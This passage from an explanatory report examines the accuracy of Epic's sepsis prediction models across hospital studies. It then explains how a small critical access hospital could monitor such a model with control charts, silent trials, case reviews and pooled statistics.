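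Epic's point about tuning is more reasonable, but it raises a problem for small hospitals. If a model is fit for use only after validation, analysis and tuning, then the 25-bed hospital, which switched on its alerts during installation, has been using a model that wasn't ready.

Epic and the researchers also interpreted the same 183 patients differently. These patients had sepsis, were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. Epic told TechTarget that the model would likely have identified these 183 people, who "otherwise might have been missed". The researchers considered the number small because it was only 7% of the sepsis cases. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in total, so there was one such patient for every 38 flagged. A hospital could reasonably decide that treating one patient for sepsis earlier is worth 38 quick checks, but it would need to know the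 ratio to make that decision.

### Why the two sets of figures differed

Singh said that Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis, and that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins and what counts as sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used hospital billing codes to decide which patients in its data had sepsis, and had taken the moment when a clinician intervened as the onset. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that this taught the model to identify patients "who will be billed for sepsis", rather than those who meet the clinical criteria. (The Michigan team used a federal surveillance definition, plus cases with a diagnosis code, two signs of inflammation and one failing organ within six hours.)

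A separate study supports this explanation. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis cases from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, which Dutta and colleagues note is the top of Epic's range. But the study was at a different hospital with different patients, so the definition of sepsis may not account for the whole gap.

Version 1 also uses antibiotic orders as an input. For example, a patient might arrive at 9:00 with a fever and a score of 4. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The antibiotic order raises the score to 9 at 10:20, which triggers an alert. At 11:00 the last laboratory result arrives and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model is credited with predicting sepsis 40 minutes in advance, even though the doctor already suspected it and the doctor's own order triggered the alert. Researchers call this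 "label leakage". A STAT investigation in September 2021 had already suggested that the choice of inputs might explain the model's poor results.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much the timing of the scores matters. Using 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, it calculated version 1's performance three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

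| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of patients developed sepsis, so an alert in the last row gave the doctor no information about the patient's risk. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

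Leakage explains only part of the drop, because sepsis is also harder to predict early in a stay, when the chart contains less. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded predictions made after treatment began, while that of version 1 of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the drop in Epic's model might have happened without leakage. With all predictions included, version 1 did only slightly better than the simple model.

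This study needed as much expertise as the first. Analysts and engineers checked by hand that the computer had extracted the right treatment orders, and its authors included computer scientists, physicians and staff from the hospital's quality analytics division. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published on its positive effects.

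### Nine hospitals in one network

Michigan is a large academic center with unusually sick patients, so its results might not apply elsewhere. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared version 1's performance at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

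Patel and colleagues later obtained the results for each hospital. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and tended to be lower where sepsis was more common. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the one where 4% did. The pattern isn't perfect, since the AUROC was only 0.60 at a hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5%.

A small hospital that transfers its sickest patients might therefore do better with version 1 than Michigan did. This is a guess, because each of the nine hospitals contributed at least about 34,000 admissions, and a full 25-bed hospital with four-day stays would need 15 years to admit that many patients.

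Smaller teams elsewhere also tested version 1, but they too had specialists. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two county emergency departments in Texas. Some of them worked in the county health system's department of health informatics and data science.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. According to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Both changes address criticisms from the Michigan group. Outside researchers and reporters seem to deserve at least some credit for the improvement, though Epic may have had its own reasons.

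Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, instead of adding up fixed weights. The first large outside test of it appeared in February 2026, more than three years after its release. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting when version 2 went live at each one. They compared the health systems using the score cutoff that identified 60% of sepsis cases.

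| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The researchers kept version 1 running in silent mode on the same patients, and version 2 outperformed it at every site and threshold. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. At one of the four health systems, the much-criticized first version performed as well as Epic had originally reported.

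Version 2 also depends less on doctors having acted already. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues saw little or no change after excluding scores that followed orders for cultures or antibiotics, but excluding those that followed a lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. In their discussion, they report no significant decline before clinical recognition of sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

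Outside evaluations have supported Epic's own figures better for version 2 than for version 1. Epic told Wong's team in a video meeting that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at its three test sites, and the outside results are similar or higher.

But the last row of the table makes the results less impressive. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour as unreliable if no complete blood count (a routine blood test) is available yet. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Those patients got no usable warning, and counting them as misses lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. The share of cases left out depends on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood, so a small hospital that calls its laboratory technician in from home at night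 might do worse than Michigan.

The four AUROCs also differ partly because they were measured on different mixes of patients. Half of MetroHealth's patients left within about five hours, so many of them had probably come to the emergency department and been sent home. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia, and every such pair raises the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, where 68% of the encounters were emergency visits without admission, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, which is the relevant figure for a doctor on a ward.

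Most alerts were still false. Over a 12-hour window, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total considerably but didn't make the rest more accurate.

### Copying another hospital's threshold

After local training, the same score means something different at each system, and it isn't a percentage risk at any of them. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9.

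For every 1,000 encounters in the study, Michigan had about 41 cases of sepsis. At a threshold of 14, the model flagged about 190 patients, 25 of whom had sepsis. Suppose Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, and half of those 25 patients had scores that peaked between 14 and 36. The model would have caught 12 or 13 cases instead of 25, and its sensitivity would have dropped from 60% to about 30%.

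If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have had the opposite problem, too many alerts. For every 1,000 encounters, Emory had about 35 sepsis cases, and a threshold of 37 flagged about 83 patients, 21 of whom had sepsis. If a threshold of 14 had wrongly flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis, as it did at Michigan, the number flagged would have risen to at least 185. The model would have caught some extra cases, but nurses would have had more than twice as many alerts to check.

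Using the vendor's default threshold has the same problem as using a neighboring hospital's. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. On the locally trained models in this study, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. The 25-bed hospital would have no way to tell whether its own result would be closer to Michigan's or to the others'.

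### The model without local training

All four systems used locally trained versions, so the study can't show how well the model works without local training. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for local training, according to Patel and colleagues, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. A critical access hospital would need about three years to collect 35,000, based on patient volumes at Mass General Brigham's two such hospitals. A small hospital is therefore more likely to use the model as supplied, or a version trained on a larger partner's patients.

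*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untrained model in silent mode on 31,951 hospital and emergency encounters at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston in 2024. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the trained models. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one. These results are fairly encouraging for a hospital that can't train the model.

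Like most other studies, Tuttle and colleagues' study first gave each patient a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. But a nurse sees a series of alerts for each patient, and each alert may or may not mean that sepsis is coming. So the researchers also went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

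In a simulation that muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. The paper suggests that an early false alarm can silence a later correct alert. A hospital that mutes alerts to spare its nurses may therefore lose useful ones without knowing it.

Tuttle's team calculated the 0.62 by averaging separate results for each hour of the stay. Dutta and colleagues also used an eight-hour window, but their AUROC of 0.84 was for individual scores from their locally trained model. Because the calculations differ, the lower figure should not be blamed on the lack of local training. A fair comparison would run the trained and untrained models on the same patients.

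### Three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham compared three sepsis definitions across 198,494 encounters, and the comparison is directly relevant to the dispute between Epic and Michigan. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, hospitals report their quality of care to Medicare under SEP-1, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event for public health surveillance. The PPV and warning time below are for the threshold that gave the best balance under each definition.

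| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, largely because so few patients meet its criteria. A vendor could quote the AUROC of 0.94 and a critic the PPV of 5.9% for the same model at the same hospitals. At the Sepsis-3 threshold, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all patients. Its PPV did not reach 50% at any threshold.

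Comparing a hospital's results with published ones requires using the same definition of sepsis. The quality nurse at the 25-bed hospital probably works with SEP-1, while Epic trains version 2 on Sepsis-3.

Another drawback of Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event is that they count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model flagged a case that doctors had missed completely, the study would record a false alarm, even though these are the model's most valuable catches.

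The formal onset may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centers read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A median warning of 3.4 hours doesn't look early by comparison. But clinicians taking a survey about sepsis are probably quicker to suspect it than a doctor on a busy shift.

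### The Northwell meta-analysis

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive models. For version 1 of the sepsis model, the combined AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), below the range Epic reported, 0.76 to 0.83.

The pooled figure adds less evidence than its 922,754 patient records suggest. It combines the nine-hospital comparison with the two Michigan studies, whose dates overlap, so many Michigan patients appear twice. It also omits the more favorable results, including the 0.83 from Cull and colleagues. The studies disagreed so strongly that their average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. The safest conclusion about version 1 is that its AUROC has ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, depending on the hospital and the definition.

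Epic's other models had mixed results. Its deterioration index, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with the 0.80 Epic reported. The end-of-life model did much worse than reported, at 0.76 rather than 0.89. A hospital therefore can't correct Epic's reported figures by subtracting a fixed amount.

An Epic spokesperson responded that the studies mostly covered first-generation models and that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for local training, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The spokesperson also said the call for local validation was consistent with Epic's guidance to customers. The studies did mostly cover first-generation models, but more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025. Epic and its critics now agree on the need for local validation.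 Northwell's researchers want hospitals to run a model silently first, pay for a local validation study and keep monitoring afterward, all of which requires someone at the hospital to do the work.

### Effects on patients

Even an inaccurate model can help patients if staff respond well to its alerts, and accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of Epic's model in MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland. The system sent sepsis alerts to physicians and pharmacists for some patients and hid them for others. Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of the hospital, according to MetroHealth. They received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

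The trial chose at random whose alerts stayed hidden, which avoids the distortions that arise when alerts change treatment. It doesn't show what the score would achieve by itself, because a pharmacist was watching for the same alerts and could prepare antibiotics. Yasir Tarabichi, who helped lead the work, argued that testing a score in isolation doesn't reflect real use. That is true, but it also means a hospital with no pharmacist on duty at night can't expect the same benefit.

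Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after their hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result because the patients were identified from billing codes and because an alert can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 cases of sepsis one year and 20 of those patients die. The next year, with the alert, it diagnoses 100 similar cases plus 50 mild ones, and 21 patients die. The death rate has fallen from 20% to 14% even though the alert hasn't saved anyone.

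Kamran and colleagues cite another study, by Burgin and colleagues, which found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when their hospital used version 1. There is even less evidence about version 2. Neither Wong's team nor Dutta's measured its effect on deaths, and both call for research on that effect.

### A model that worked elsewhere

A sepsis model can stay accurate when it moves to another hospital. Duke University's health system in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, and researchers tested it on past records from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues report an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, across roughly 205,000 encounters. They describe the performance as robust, with little variation between sites.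 This is good evidence that a model from an academic center can rank patients well in community hospitals.

The results come only from emergency departments, where version 2 of Epic's model also does best. Despite the high AUROC, false alarms were common. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the PPV averaged over every level of sensitivity, was between 0.18 and 0.25, compared with 0.24 for Epic's version 2 at Mass General Brigham under the Sepsis-3 definition.

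The developers of Sepsis Watch had a large part in Summa's test of the model. Seven of the paper's fifteen authors, including Mark Sendak, Suresh Balu and William Ratliff, had also written *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), which describes how Duke built and installed it. They had an interest in a good result, but they also knew best how to match Summa's data to the model's inputs. A community hospital that wanted the same check on another model would have to find a developer willing to do that work, or someone independent who could do it.

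## What a small hospital can measure with its own cases

Even if the 25-bed hospital hired a statistician, that person would soon run short of sepsis cases to analyze. Dutta and colleagues' study of Epic's sepsis model included two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, which had 11,215 encounters between them in 168 days. The yearly figures below assume that the two hospitals were equally busy and that the rest of the year resembled the study period. That period ran from mid-March to the end of August and missed most of the winter's respiratory infections, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

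| Definition | Cases at both hospitals | Cases per hospital per year | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 102 | 111 | 0.89 (0.86 to 0.92) |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 31 | 34 | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.94) |
| SEP-1 | 19 | 21 | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) |

The AUROCs are encouraging for small hospitals that belong to a large system. Even with 102 cases, the interval easily excludes a result like version 1's 0.63 at Michigan. A few cases can give a fairly precise AUROC because it compares each one with all of the roughly 11,000 encounters without sepsis. But emergency visits that are easy to rank probably raise these figures, as at MetroHealth. A high AUROC also doesn't show what share of sepsis cases the hospital's own alert threshold catches. The hospital needs the sensitivity for that, which depends only on the patients who had sepsis.

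### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the model catches 60% of sepsis cases at first, and a fault then lowers its sensitivity to 45%. The number of cases needed to notice the change is:

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (for a test that looks for changes in both directions), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₀ = 0.60 and p₁ = 0.45, the top of the fraction is (0.960 + 0.418)², or 1.90, and the bottom is 0.0225, which gives about 85 cases. A hospital with 111 cases a year would need nine months to collect them, and one with 21 a year would need four years.

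Those waits are underestimates, because the formula assumes the hospital knows the original 60% sensitivity exactly. If it had to measure that sensitivity too, it would need about 173 cases from before the fault and 173 from after it. Collecting each set would take 19 months at 111 cases a year, or more than eight years at 21 a year, by which time the hospital would probably have a different model.

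A yearly report has the same weakness. With 21 cases and a true sensitivity of 60%, the estimate is uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way, so a result of 45% one year and 70% the next could easily be due to chance. With 111 cases, the uncertainty is 9 points either way. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) suggests aiming for a 95% interval no wider than 10 points, or 5 either way. That takes about 369 cases, which one of these hospitals would need more than three years to collect under Sepsis-3 and about 18 years under SEP-1.

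Many critical access hospitals have even fewer cases than the two in Dutta's study, which each had about 12,200 encounters a year. *2025 National CAH Quality Inventory & Assessment National Report* (Pick and Barclay, 2026) covers 1,271 critical access hospitals, over 92% of the national total. The median hospital had 5,467 emergency visits in 2024 and an average of 2.9 patients in its beds on any day. If sepsis were as common among those emergency visits as in Dutta's study, the median hospital would see about 50 cases a year under Sepsis-3 and 9 under SEP-1. Collecting 85 cases would take it about 20 months under Sepsis-3 or nine years under SEP-1.

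A large drop in sensitivity is much easier to detect than a small one. If sensitivity fell from 60% to 20%, about a dozen cases would usually be enough to show it. Collecting that many would take roughly six weeks at 111 cases a year and seven months at 21. A small hospital can therefore find out from its own cases that a model has nearly stopped working, but it can't tell a fairly good model from a mediocre one in any useful time.

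### Watching the share of patients flagged

Hospitals can count alerts without waiting for a diagnosis, and they have far more patient encounters than sepsis cases. The usual tool is a control chart, which plots one figure over time with limits that mark the range of ordinary chance variation. Many quality departments already use these charts for infections or falls. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) proposed applying hospitals' existing quality-improvement methods to clinical models.

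For a proportion, such as the share of encounters in which the model flagged the patient, the formula in ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a guide from an English health service trust, is:

limits = p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ n)

p̄ is the average share over a baseline period and n is the number of encounters in the month. At a threshold of 9, Epic's model flagged 21% of encounters across Mass General Brigham. (The share at the two critical access hospitals was probably lower, since fewer of their patients had sepsis.) With 1,000 encounters a month, the square root is 0.0129 and the limits are about 17% and 25%. If the temperature feed failed and the share fell to 12%, the quality nurse would see it on the next monthly chart. The nurse should count each patient once, however many alerts that patient set off, because the formula assumes independent yes-or-no results.

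Smaller faults take longer to show. If the share flagged dropped from 21% to 16%, the hospital would have an 84% chance of seeing a point below the lower limit in the first month. If it dropped only to 19%, the chance would be 7% in any month, and the fault would go unnoticed for 15 months on average. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* explains that the multiplier of 3 is a default that users can change. With a multiplier of 2, the hospital would notice the drop to 19% after about three months on average, but it would get a false alarm about every two years instead of every 30 years. I think that is a good trade for a single model if the first response to an alarm is only a phone call to the laboratory.

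The chart also needs enough patients to keep its limits narrow. A hospital with 456 encounters a month, the median number of emergency visits, would have limits of about 15% and 27%. A hospital with three inpatients at a time and four-day stays would admit about 22 patients a month. If the model scored only those patients, the limits would be zero and 47%. That hospital would do better to plot one point every six months or have the model score emergency patients as well.

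Mayo Clinic has found broken feeds by counting how often its algorithms run. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how it monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built itself, using control charts and a weekly email that lists how often each one ran. The count fell to zero for two algorithms. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of brain scan, so the scans no longer reached the software. In the other, a change in the technical systems had cut off a prostate algorithm. Before the monitoring began in 2024, the team often learned about missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them. Mayo has far more staff than a critical access hospital, but these two algorithms averaged only about 30 runs a week each, and almost any hospital whose software can produce a weekly email of counts could use one.

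A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up deviations instead of judging each month separately. Suppose a patient had a 20% chance of being flagged at baseline, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a flag have doubled. If the model flags that patient, the running total rises by 0.51. If it doesn't, the total falls by 0.18. When the total passes a preset limit, the model is probably flagging more patients than it used to.

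*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tried this on two commercial chest X-ray products, adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers ran the products on past X-rays from two British hospital trusts. Each trust's data stayed on site, and a central dashboard received only summaries. Among 898 X-rays at one trust, most findings were stable and four produced a drift signal. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because the team ran many charts without correcting for the number of charts. The other trust has no such results because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A hospital that plans to review its model every quarter should therefore find out how long the vendor keeps the model's scores.

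A chart of alerts can't show whether the model is flagging the right patients. Of 1,000 encounters a month, about nine would involve sepsis. At a threshold of 9, the model would catch seven or eight of them if it performed as it did across Mass General Brigham. If a fault made it flag 21% of patients at random, it would catch about two, but the chart would look the same. A point outside the limits doesn't prove a fault either, because a bad flu season can raise the share of patients flagged while the model works properly. Largely for this reason, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* for testing separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance.

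### Silent mode before launch

A control chart needs a baseline, and the best time to collect one is while the model runs in silent mode, before clinicians see any alerts. A silent period also avoids the distortion that arises when alerts prompt treatment. Ansari and colleagues say this distortion grows as the model becomes more successful.

The length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. A small hospital may have trouble collecting enough cases. In three silent months with 1,000 encounters each, a hospital like those in Dutta's study would collect about 28 cases under Sepsis-3 and could measure a sensitivity of 60% only to within 18 percentage points. Under SEP-1 it would have five cases. *The silent trial*, which describes a trial of this kind for a model that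 reads kidney ultrasounds, lists enough patients and AI expertise among the conditions for success.

From the same three months, the hospital could estimate the share of patients flagged to within about 1.5 percentage points. It could also learn how many alerts the night shift should expect, which inputs are often blank, and whether scores arrive in time to be useful. A short silent period is therefore worthwhile even when it can't establish accuracy. The hospital could get more cases by asking the vendor to run the model on several years of past records, though these may contain results that weren't yet available at the time of the prediction.

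Hospitals have little agreed guidance on how to do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide variation in how researchers describe and report silent trials, and no formal guidance for health care. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* says an international project called CANAIRI is writing guidelines. The project's leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

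After the silent period, a hospital can turn on alerts gradually. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes starting with a few beds or one unit, with a fixed response to each alert and rules for stopping. It is too late for the 25-bed hospital to do this with its current model, but if the vendor releases a new version, the hospital could ask to run it silently alongside the old one for a few months.

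### A monthly routine for a quality nurse

*AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reports that most organizations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It advises health systems to set a schedule, name the measures that staff must report, and decide which results would trigger a formal re-evaluation. A nurse who already compiles quality reports could do much of this for a sepsis model. Nobody seems to have published how long this work takes, so the hours below are rough guesses for one model at a hospital with 1,000 encounters a month.

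| Monthly step | What it can catch | Likely hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count flagged patients and plot their share | Broken feeds, changed thresholds, new versions | 1 |
| Compare the model's inputs with the charts of 20 patients | Blank results, wrong units, new codes | 2 to 3 |
| Review each confirmed case that had no timely alert | Kinds of patient the model misses | 2 |
| Review 20 flagged patients | Repeated causes of false alarms, unrecorded sepsis | 3 to 4 |
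| Compare the results with the switch-off rule | Delay in acting on a known problem | Under 1 |

The total is a little over one working day a month. It doesn't include building the reports, which requires someone who can extract scores and alert times from the EHR. If the hospital's IT staff can't do that, the routine can't start without help from the vendor or a partner hospital.

To check the inputs, the nurse needs to see the values the model received, because a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L looks correct in the chart even if the model processes it as 4 mg/dL. Twenty patients are enough to reveal a fault that affects every patient, but probably not one that affects a rarely ordered test. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends tracking accuracy, missing inputs and the rate of positive outputs, and reassessing a model whenever someone changes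 how its inputs are mapped. The nurse should therefore repeat this check on the day a new analyzer goes into service instead of waiting for the end of the month.

Reviewing missed cases starts with a list of patients who had sepsis. If the hospital reports SEP-1 to Medicare, the nurse has already reviewed some of these charts in a 63-step process. Language models may eventually shorten that work. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a San Diego trial in which an AI system's answers matched the comparison review 86% of the time on whether the patient had an infection and 88% of the time on severe sepsis. At that level of agreement, a person would still have to check the answers.

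For each case, the nurse checks whether an alert appeared before a doctor ordered antibiotics or cultures. At a threshold of 9, the model might miss one or two of the month's nine cases. That is too few to calculate anything, but after a year the nurse would have about 20 missed cases and might notice, for example, that most of those patients arrived at night, when blood results come back slowly. If a patient was transferred to a larger hospital and diagnosed with sepsis an hour after the ambulance arrived, the sending hospital's records may never include the diagnosis, so the nurse has to ask the larger hospital for it.

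A sample of flagged patients is a poor way to measure the PPV. If the model had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as it did across Mass General Brigham, only about 4% of flagged patients at a critical access hospital would have sepsis, and a sample of 20 would probably include one or none. The nurse can get a better figure by dividing the number of confirmed cases that the model flagged by the total number of flagged patients. The PPV is worth calculating because a model can have an acceptable AUROC and still be wrong about most of the patients it flags, as an oversight committee found in IHI's example of a model for heart failure readmissions. Reading the 20 charts is still useful because it shows what keeps setting off false alarms and may turn up patients whose sepsis nobody recorded.

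A switch-off rule should be simple enough to apply without a statistician. A hospital could, for example, pause the alerts if the model misses six or more of the last ten confirmed cases. If the model normally catches 82% of cases, about one in 270 batches of ten cases would trigger a pause by chance. If sensitivity had fallen to 30%, 85% of batches would trigger one. At a higher alert threshold, where the model normally catches only 60% of cases, one batch in six would trigger a pause by chance, so the hospital would have to choose a different number of misses, such as eight. The rule should also name the person who turns off the alerts and the manual screening that replaces them.

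Tools that write text don't have the same shortage of cases, because staff can check any document as soon as the tool has written it. If a nurse compares 30 discharge summaries with the charts and finds no missing drug allergies, the true rate of such omissions could still be as high as 10%. If the nurse finds none in 300 summaries, the rate is probably below 1%. Checking 300 summaries at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which a small hospital could spread over a year.

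### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Researchers have developed ways to estimate a model's accuracy before any diagnoses are available. The simplest uses the model's own predicted risks. For the ten invented patients in the first section, these risks added up to 3.0 expected cases, 2.3 of them among the four flagged patients. Without knowing who developed sepsis, a hospital could estimate a sensitivity of 2.3 ÷ 3.0, or 77%, and a PPV of 2.3 ÷ 4, or 58%. The actual figures were 67% and 50%, so the estimates were fairly close.

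These estimates are only as accurate as the model's calibration. If a new treatment halved every patient's risk and the scores stayed the same, the estimated PPV would still be 58% while the real PPV fell by about half. Epic's sepsis score isn't a percentage risk, so someone would first have to convert it into one using patients whose outcomes are known.

Another approach, importance weighting, uses past patients with known outcomes and gives more weight to those who resemble current patients. Suppose 15% of flagged patients over 65 had sepsis, compared with 5% of younger ones. If the two groups were equally common, the PPV was 10%. If 80% of flagged patients are now over 65, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5%, or 13%. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, such methods commonly assume that only the mix of patients has changed, and that patients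 with the same data still have the same probability of the outcome. A switch in laboratory units or a new treatment breaks that assumption, so these methods work best for changes in patient mix, which do a model the least harm.

They also need a fair amount of data. *CaliPPer* (2026), a paper on predicting how immune molecules bind, gives minimum sample sizes for two existing estimators. One, PAPE, needs about 6,000 reference samples and 2,000 more for each new estimate. A hospital with 1,000 encounters a month would need six months of encounters with known outcomes, and could then make one estimate every two months. The other, M-CBPE, needs only about 300 to 600 samples per estimate.

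Most recent tests involve medical images. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool designed mainly for images taken under varying conditions, and presents it as a supplement to ordinary validation. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-rays, warns that a change in the data can alter the indirect measure without causing more errors, and that errors can increase while the measure stays the same. A hospital that relied on this measure alone could therefore react to a false alarm or miss a real increase in errors.

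*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which five additional models check a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain. If few of the five agree with the product, the radiologist gets a warning. On nearly 3,000 scans, the warnings improved accuracy when the product had reported a bleed. When it had reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false warnings often outweighed the benefit. That is a problem for small hospitals, where most serious conditions are rare. Each new use also requires labeled scans to train the five checking models, so a hospital without informatics staff would have to buy such a system.

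### Combining results from several hospitals

Hospitals that use the same model could also combine their cases. Simply adding them together hides differences between hospitals, so statisticians often use a hierarchical model, which assumes that the hospitals are similar but not identical. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) applies one to deaths after children's heart surgery at 12 English hospitals, including Bristol, where an inquiry had investigated claims of excess deaths. Applied to sensitivity, the same model is:

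Yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, πᵢ), log(πᵢ ÷ (1 − πᵢ)) = θᵢ, θᵢ ~ Normal(β, ω²)

Hospital i has nᵢ sepsis cases. The model caught Yᵢ of them, and its true sensitivity at that hospital is πᵢ. The second part converts πᵢ to a scale without upper or lower limits. In the third, hospitals vary around a shared average β, with a spread of ω.

This pulls each hospital's result toward the average, with the largest effect on small hospitals. Suppose the model caught 9 of a hospital's 21 cases, or 43%, while sensitivity at similar hospitals averages 60% with a standard deviation of 8 points. A simplified calculation gives the hospital's own result a weight of 36%, for a combined estimate of 54%. The uncertainty falls from about 21 points either way to 13.

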